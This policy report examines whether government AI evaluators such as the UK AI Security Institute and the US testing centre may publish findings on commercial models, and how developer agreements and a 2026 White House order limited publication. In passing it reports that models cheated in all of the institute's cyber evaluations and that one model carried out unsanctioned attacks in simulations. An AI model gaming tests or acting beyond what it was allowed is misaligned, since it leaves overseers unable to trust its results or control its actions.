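# Legal Rights to Publish Government Evaluations of Commercial AI Models

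## Who tests AI models for governments, and who decides what is published

Statutes and contract terms determine whether a public body that has tested a company's AI model may, or must, publish its findings. In this report, the public body is called a government evaluator and the company that built the model is called the developer. The two best-known evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, referred to here as the US centre. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The US centre is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 CAISSI.

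UK AISI does not license models. In its early statement of purpose, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute says that it is not a regulator, does not aim to declare any system safe, and leaves release decisions to the companies. Its options after a worrying result are therefore to tell the developer, brief ministers or publish. Only publication lets outsiders judge whether anyone acted on the result.

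### What an evaluation produces

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes four kinds of test. The kind that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions with automatic grading. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a long task, often to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to help with, say, the steps of a crime, or try to get round the safeguards that make it refuse. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Expert red-teaming and human studies can take several weeks.

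The tests produce scores and transcripts, which are logs of what the model wrote and did during a task. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports that the institute has produced thousands of transcripts. Evaluators study them because a model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut may get the same score as one that did the work. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its publication list, *Updates on AISI's work*.

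The evaluator uses this material to judge risk, as in UK AISI and CAISI's short public report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known weaknesses in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders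 and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The wording of the judgement and caveats in such a report is much more open to argument than the numbers, so a developer who dislikes the result will naturally try to change that wording.

### Why the evaluator needs the developer

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the files and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. An evaluator could test a closed model after its release, as a customer would, but it would learn less and get its results later.

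To test a model well, UK AISI wants a "helpful only" version, which answers requests that the released version would refuse. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen tasks. A test of the public version may measure the safeguards and miss what the model could do if somebody broke them. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators ran the closed US models with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. The institute also asks for the company's own test results and regular talks with its technical staff. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before public release, so the developer must provide a model that nobody else has.

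Where no law requires the developer to give this help, it can set conditions, which may include a say over publication. Testing without the developer's permission is also risky. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which reviews earlier research on outside testing, notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats.

### From test to public report

Suppose an evaluator finds, before a model is released, that it can break into a company network. Someone can block or change that finding at several points before it is published.

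The access agreement, the contract or memorandum under which a developer lets an evaluator in, can determine before testing begins whether the findings may be published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms under which outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. One option it discusses is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the engagement. A ban on taking notes or copies offsite can have a similar effect, as can a short testing window, because either leaves the evaluator with little to publish. An interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now get as little as five days. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, five days might be enough to run the automated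 tests, but not to check the results and write them up.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a comment period on the draft report, a fixed time in which the developer can point out factual errors while the evaluator keeps editorial control. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose letting the company dispute the final findings, sending technical disputes to a separate expert panel, and keeping unresolved issues visible in the record. Under both proposals, the company can object but does not decide the outcome. UK AISI drafts its report, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make, before it receives the model. It adopted this practice to save time and improve quality, but the practice may also help during review, because anyone who holds both the early draft and a later version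 can see how much a claim has changed.

Redaction removes specified passages on stated grounds. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Almost any bad finding about a product could hurt sales and so be called "commercially sensitive", so a great deal depends on who applies that test. Charnock and colleagues would have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect its conclusions, which would at least warn the reader.

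A government evaluator may also need its superiors' approval to publish a report, so pressure not to publish can come from the government even when no developer is involved. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal account that Trump administration officials told the US centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports. An agreement with a developer, however well drafted, does not prevent this.

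Delaying a report can have the same effect as refusing to publish it. A report published before launch can affect whether and how the company releases the model, but if it comes out six months later, most users may have already stopped using that model.

Finally, the evaluator will want access to the developer's next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could cost them future access, because developers take part voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues add other motives for leniency, including friendly relations with the developer's staff, hopes of a job there and fear of legal action. They are writing mainly about private evaluators. Civil servants do not depend on the developer's fees, but they need the same access and may have the same job prospects. This argument about incentives is hard to test,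 because an evaluator can hold back without being told to and without leaving a written record.

### Veto, softening, delay and correction

A veto is a right to block publication of a finding altogether. The exit clause gives the developer a veto, and a rule requiring a minister to approve every report gives the minister one.

Softening is a change to the wording, emphasis or detail of a finding, made at the subject's request, that weakens it without correcting an error. Take an invented case. The evaluator's draft reads:

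> The model completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and its safeguards stopped none of them.

After talks with the developer, the published sentence reads:

> The model showed some ability to carry out a simulated attack under laboratory conditions.

Everything in the published version is true, but it leaves out the success rate and the failure of the safeguards, and adds a phrase suggesting that the result may not matter.

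Suppose instead that the developer had shown from the logs that the evaluator's own script gave the model a password in one of the six successful runs. If the evaluator checked, agreed, and changed "six" to "five", that would be a legitimate correction, because the finding would be more accurate, though weaker. Real requests are often harder to classify, because a developer can present almost any softening as needed context, and some context is fair. For example, the absence of defenders in the Kimi K3 simulation does affect what the result means. A reasonable test is whether the developer can point to something the evaluator can verify, and whether the evaluator would have made the same change if a stranger had suggested it.

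Delaying publication does not change an evaluation's wording. A delay of a few weeks is easy to defend if it gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it, but a delay with no end date works as a veto on publication.

### The power to publish and the duty to publish

A publication power legally permits an evaluator to publish, while a publication duty legally requires it to, usually by a deadline and with listed exceptions. In 2024, UK AISI said that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security material. That aim lets the institute and those above it decide what to publish. Outsiders cannot tell which results are missing and have no deadline to hold the institute to.

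A legal power to publish lets an evaluator release results over a developer's objection, unless the evaluator has signed that power away in the access agreement. It does not help if the evaluator's superior would rather not publish. A duty to publish binds the superior as well, but somebody must be able to enforce it, and wide exceptions can make it ineffective. A duty to publish test results also does not create a right to carry out tests, so a developer that expects an unwelcome report could decline the next evaluation unless another law requires it to cooperate.

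### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

The British government justified founding its institute by arguing for public accountability. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* pointed out that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. If a government withholds the findings of such a test, nobody else can supply them, but the sensitive knowledge behind the test makes parts of them hard to release.

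Publication also lets others check the work. The Kimi K3 report states that its overall estimate of the model's cyber ability was based on a single benchmark and was less certain than the estimates for other models. Readers can therefore give it less weight, which they could not know to do if only the verdict had been published. Other researchers can also build on published methods. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging the White House to allow publication where possible, partly because the US centre's research helps the people who build models and benchmarks.

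The evidence is more mixed on whether publicity is needed to get faults fixed. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also describes sharing findings with companies so that they can strengthen safeguards. Private reporting evidently works when the developer is willing and able to fix the fault before launch. Publicity matters most when the repair is expensive or would delay a launch while competitors go ahead, because a private report puts no outside pressure on the company.

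Developers have secrets that competitors would want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and that other safety information could help malicious actors. The company's solution is to show evaluators the material and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. How much they may publish is in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. Trade secret law may also forbid a public body from disclosing some information, even if the access agreement allows it.

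Some details are dangerous to publish. A working method for removing a model's safeguards, for example, is useful to criminals as well as to the developer. Disclosure can also spoil a test, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. UK AISI gave the risk of manipulation as its reason for keeping details of its methods confidential. Evaluators can reduce this risk by combining public and private tests, as the British and American bodies did for Kimi K3.

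These are mostly reasons to cut passages from a report, and they seldom justify hiding a finding, because an evaluator can usually report that a model's safeguards failed without explaining how to defeat them. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered disclosure on this principle. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. They also insist that protection for proprietary information should not let a company suppress material findings.

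The risk of losing voluntary access to models can count against publishing any adverse finding. Charnock and colleagues accept that secrecy and exit clauses may make developers more willing to take part, but still recommend that developers have no right to block findings. It is uncertain how many developers would withdraw. UK AISI has published assessments of named closed models, including *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. So at least some unflattering results are published, although a list of published reports cannot show how many others were withheld.

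## The US testing centre: company agreements and the 2026 halt to public reports

No federal statute requires developers to let the US government test their models, so the US centre relies on agreements with companies. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both were memoranda of understanding, which usually set out how two parties intend to cooperate and are less binding than contracts. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after release.

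Within months, before the end of 2024, the institute and UK AISI published joint reports on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models were closed, so each company had at least once tolerated a government publishing findings about a named product. It is not known whether either company had a say over the wording.

### Agreements with five companies

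The Trump administration later had the agreements rewritten. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs".

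According to the announcement, the centre can test a model before and after its release and do other research with the company. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST lists three benefits: sharing information, prompting voluntary improvements to products, and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. Private reports would serve all three, and the announcement doesn't mention public ones.

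Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements. Transformer reported the removal in July in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and found no explanation for it. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

None of the agreements is public, including the two memoranda of 2024, their renegotiated versions and the three agreements of May 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer may veto a report, how long it has to comment on a draft, or what it may redact. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, so the agreements may well include a clause granting it, but nobody has produced one. It would be especially useful to know whether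 the renegotiation changed the terms on publication. The centre published reports on two American models within four months of signing its first agreements and, as far as its public record shows, has devoted none to an American model since.

### More than 40 evaluations, few public reports

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure appears to cover only work under the company agreements, and one model may account for several evaluations, so the centre may hold fewer than 40 unpublished reports. Even so, the public has seen very little of this work. NIST's list of the centre's output shows no separate report on an American model after the joint testing with UK AISI in 2024. The list omits at least one report on a Chinese model, but a government report on a new GPT or Claude model would have been hard to miss.

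The centre was more open about Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. Two months later, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Kimi K3's maker, Moonshot AI, and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

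CAISI next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026, and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas and put the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek's model also scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5. On the scale in the centre's 2026 reports, a 400-point gain means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point gain means about three times the odds.

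### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the order. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order, and the centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, replying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

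The Journal attributed the pause to officials' growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected organisations that would look for security weaknesses, but it released a public version with more safeguards in the week of the Journal's story. The pause began just as independent findings on those safeguards would have been most useful to the public.

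President Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. The order, as quoted in a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), instructs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA does electronic intelligence, and the other agency helps defend civilian networks. The three officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

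Participation is voluntary. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, developers may give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the US centre was already doing. NIST, as a standards institute, publishes routinely, but under the new arrangement the default is secrecy, since a classified result is withheld until someone with authority releases it.

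The usual reasons for withholding attack methods and test tasks apply to some of this work. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order also aims to protect American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries. That aim is harder to limit as a reason for withholding findings, because almost any detailed finding about an American model might interest a foreign competitor. It also gives the government and the developer the same reason not to publish.

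When test results are secret, the public has to trust the officials who read them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests had given the public less reason to do so. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic temporarily took them offline. The US centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Without seeing the findings, outsiders could not judge whether the controls made sense.

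Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He also praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models that could lead businesses to avoid them. He asked only that the White House let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter did not accuse anyone of breaking a law, and there was no legal duty to publish that he could have cited.

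### Reports that continued after the order

Some reports still came out despite the halt. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July. On 17 September the centre published its findings on a successor, GLM-5.3, which it rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, their study of the model for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

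These dates complicate later accounts of the halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre "stopped publishing its research". That matches the public record for separate reports on American models, but not for Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the centre could still publish. The evaluators downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on their own cloud servers, so they needed nothing from Z.ai. They found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models they tested.

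The same report prints scores for American models as a yardstick:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attack milestones reached in Chrome's code engine | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles solved | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench: hidden checks passed after rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

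So the centre did publish findings on closed American models after the June order. Some came from versions that the public could not use, because the developers' system-level safeguards were off. But the report's only information on how dangerous Mythos Preview is concerns its ability to attack software, which is much better than GLM-5.2's. The report has no section on Mythos Preview's weaknesses and does not assess what an attacker could do with it. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI gave a little more context for the American results. Four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack on a corporate network, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts, but the text does not name them.

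The security argument only partly explains this pattern. An unreleased American model may have abilities that foreign governments don't know about, and publishing its scores would reveal them. This concern mostly disappears once the model is on sale. Anyone who read the GLM-5.2 report could learn that a model they could download for free would help build software attacks. That warning is useful to defenders, and attackers could have discovered the same thing themselves, but officials could say the same about many findings on released American models.

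### Developer consent or government policy

The American reports may be missing because the developers have to agree to them. This would explain much of the record. The Chinese models in the centre's reports were open-weight or about to become so, and the centre did not need permission from DeepSeek or Z.ai. An unreleased American model reaches the centre only if its developer provides it, and the developer can attach conditions. The timing also fits, since the gap in separate reports on American models began after 2024, well before the White House ordered a pause.

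Several facts suggest that it is not the whole explanation. The centre was evidently able to get consent in 2024. In July 2026 it published scores from American models with safeguards disabled, so either the agreements allowed some publication or the developers approved those figures. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, yet it has published assessments of closed models from the same companies. Developers also include its findings in system cards, the reports they issue on their own models. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The British agreements may have different terms, but these developers do allow some government findings to be made public.

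Some tests do not require special access. For its GLM-5.2 report, the centre used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and it ran the safeguard tests on the same configuration the public uses. It could report on a released American model the same way, although it would miss what the model can do with its safeguards off. It could test an American open-weight model without the developer's help. One of the OpenAI models in the 2025 DeepSeek comparison, gpt-oss, was open-weight, but NIST lists no separate report on it, which a lack of developer consent cannot easily explain.

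The other explanation is government policy. For the period after June 2026, the reported order and the reports on Chinese models published despite it are direct evidence of this. The evidence for the earlier period is circumstantial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Such an office may prefer to raise a fault privately with an American company. Comparisons with Chinese models carry less risk because the American models usually perform better, and Budd's letter shows that such comparisons have political support.

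A shortage of money could have had the same effect. A public report takes staff time that a private briefing does not, and the centre is small. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan's tasks on AI readiness. UK AISI has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. But the US centre still produced reports on Chinese models, one of them 21 pages long, so although limited resources forced it to choose which models to report on, they do not explain its choice.

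Policy is therefore the better explanation for the period since June 2026. For the 18 months before that, a consent clause, caution about embarrassing American companies and a lack of staff are all plausible, and seeing the agreements would help to tell them apart. If the June order is the only obstacle, the White House can remove it in a day, but if the agreements also give developers a veto, reports on unreleased models will stay blocked until somebody renegotiates the agreements.

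### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order called for a framework for companies to submit models for testing. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised one. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. Later that month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

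The framework could settle who receives the results, whether a developer may object to their release, and whether the public gets even a summary, though it may not address any of these points. Participating companies will presumably learn their obligations, but users of the models will not know what testing took place or what counted as a pass.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records about the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal documents. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents. Cairncross, who reportedly helped to halt the centre's reports, heads that office. The case shows that even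 a lawsuit and an agreement may not be enough to obtain records after the fact.

The government had kept AI test results from the public before. In August 2025 Wired reported that NIST had never published a report on an October 2024 red-teaming exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. People involved told the magazine that NIST had held back this and other AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. On that account, NIST did so without any company objecting or anyone ordering it to. NIST was already free to publish, so a legal power to publish would not have changed the outcome, though a duty to publish by a deadline might have.

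### Who controls the centre

Control of the centre has shifted towards the White House during 2026. In April the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

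In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official defended the move, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If Cairncross accepted then, he was already helping to run the centre when he gave the June order.

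By early November, two former officials were saying that the centre's staff informally reported to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre could gain influence inside government while telling the public less. Its staff now report, at least informally, to the people most likely to ask them to soften findings, which may make such requests harder to resist.

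Congress has so far had little effect. In August its members began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer the specific questions, ABC News reported. No law sets out the centre's duties, so its superiors can redirect its work without asking Congress first. A pending bill would write those duties into law.

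There was no sign of a reversal by early December 2026. The centre's newest entries on NIST's list are guidance: a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The latest model assessment on the list is of GLM-5.3.

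## The UK AI Security Institute: publishing without a statute

UK AISI has published more about American models than the US centre has, though its legal basis for publishing is no firmer. It is a unit of a government department, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and no law protects its right to publish or requires it to publish. A British department does not usually need a statute to publish a report, so the institute can release its findings if ministers don't object and no contract or confidentiality law prevents it. Ministers can also tell it not to publish, as the White House reportedly told the US centre in June 2026.

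The government has already moved the institute once without asking Parliament for a new law. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023. Responsibility for the institute would pass to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and would also take charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI. A department that has to promote AI might prefer a gentler report on its dangers, although there is no public evidence that this has happened. Transformer noted in July that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Such close ties probably make the government more likely to consider the institute's findings, but they leave little distance between the institute and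 the politicians.

On 29 November, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day, Burnham read out parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and promised to release it, according to the transcript posted by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter was on the government's website that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). This was unusually quick and open, but the decision was Burnham's, and he released the letter because he wanted people to read it.

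### What the institute says about publishing

Under its 2024 policy, the institute publishes only some of its results. The policy gives three grounds for withholding information: that it is proprietary, that it bears on national security, or that it is "sensitive". The first ground mainly protects developers, and the second protects the state. "Sensitive" information could involve either, and the policy does not define the word or specify who applies it.

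UK AISI also said in that policy that it could not test every released model. It chooses models by their likely danger, using rough signs such as the computing power used in training and how many people will have access to the model. A missing report may therefore mean only that the institute never tested the model. In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*).

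Developers hear about many findings before the public does. Narayan said the institute works closely with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest fixes. Under the 2024 policy, the institute gives this feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. The policy does not specify how long a developer has to respond, whether the developer sees a draft of the public report, or what happens if the developer objects to a sentence.

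The policy also does not specify when results will be published. In 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that it had tested a frontier model before release and would share more about such work "in due course". A developer or minister who wanted to delay publication would not have to break any commitment to do so.

### Reports on a named model

The institute publishes most openly when it issues a report under its own name and identifies the model. In April 2026 it published such a report on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had early access to the model. The institute had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could check Anthropic's claims by comparing the model with earlier ones.

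UK AISI first tested Mythos Preview on self-contained hacking puzzles. The model solved 73% of those at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute then tested it on two simulated network attacks. One was the 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also an Anthropic model. Mythos Preview did not finish the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial equipment.

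A second report followed in May, after the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Both reports came out while the model was new and defenders could still use the warning.

The institute wrote the April report in its own voice. Its caveats read like an evaluator's, since they all concern the test itself, and some make the model look less dangerous and others more. The institute warned that the simulations had no active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. It added that the failure on Cooling Tower was little evidence of how the model would do against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT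 part of the network. It also expected higher scores with more computation, since performance was still rising at the limit of the test. The institute does not say whether Anthropic saw a draft or asked for changes.

The Mythos reports are weaker evidence of the institute's independence than they look, because the finding that the model was very good at hacking supported Anthropic's own claim that it was too powerful for general release. A finding that the developer would rather not see published would be a better test. The institute's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks comes closer, since few companies would want to publicize such attacks, but outsiders don't know what the first draft said.

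### Pooled results that name no developer

The institute also publishes findings about frontier models as a group. Its main such publication is the Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing, according to Computer Weekly. At the launch, Narayan presented it as evidence that the government was working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide release.

In May 2026, the institute published a more recent pooled finding on the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House of Commons in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. That rate is roughly a twelvefold increase in a year and a half. The institute has pooled results without naming models from the start. Its 2024 policy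 paper included a test of unnamed language models on 101 microbiology questions, in which accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The institute chooses the wording when it pools results, and an individual developer has much less reason to dispute it. Pooling also lets the institute use tests of unreleased models without revealing any one company's secrets. For a minister deciding whether hacking by AI is becoming a serious problem, the trend across models may be more useful than a score for one product.

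An average result across companies is much less useful to someone choosing between products. A hospital cannot learn from it which company's safeguards fail most often, and the company with the worst safeguards avoids embarrassment. An average can also hide a developer's refusal to cooperate, unless the institute lists the models it tested and those it asked for but did not get. The institute could therefore publish pooled results regularly and still never publish a finding that a particular developer disliked.

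### Findings in the developer's own system card

Developers publish other findings themselves, such as the vulnerabilities listed in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable. Transformer does not give a count of these vulnerabilities, but the institute found a dozen or more weaknesses in GPT-5, which suggests how many there might be.

The developer decides what a system card says and how much space each finding gets, even if it prints text that the institute supplied or agrees a summary with the institute. A sentence such as "Government testers found several weaknesses, which we fixed" could describe trivial flaws or a method that defeated every safeguard. If the institute thought a summary was misleading, it could publish its own version, but it would need ministers' agreement and would be contradicting a company whose next model it hoped to test.

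The subject of a finding can affect where it is published, as happened with the Mythos models. The institute's April report covered how well Mythos Preview could attack computer systems, but did not assess the safeguards meant to stop customers from using that skill. The vulnerabilities that Transformer mentions were in Anthropic's card for the later release. The risk of helping attackers is a respectable reason for this division, but it also lets the developer describe failed safeguards, the findings that reflect worst on it.

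One advantage of system cards is that they usually come out with the model. A government finding in a system card on launch day may reach more customers than one on a government web page a month later. Ideally the institute would publish its own short statement the same day, so readers could compare the two.

At the November hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked whether the companies would really accept the government's principles, and Burnham answered by describing his talks with them.

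### The case for statutory powers

British politicians have worried about access to models for longer than about publication of results. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models. By the following spring, Politico was reporting that the institute had been unable to get access to some of them before release. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee took up the issue in 2024. According to Tech Monitor, its chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Doing so would have needed no new law, and the information would have been hard to call a trade secret, since it would reveal only that a company had refused.

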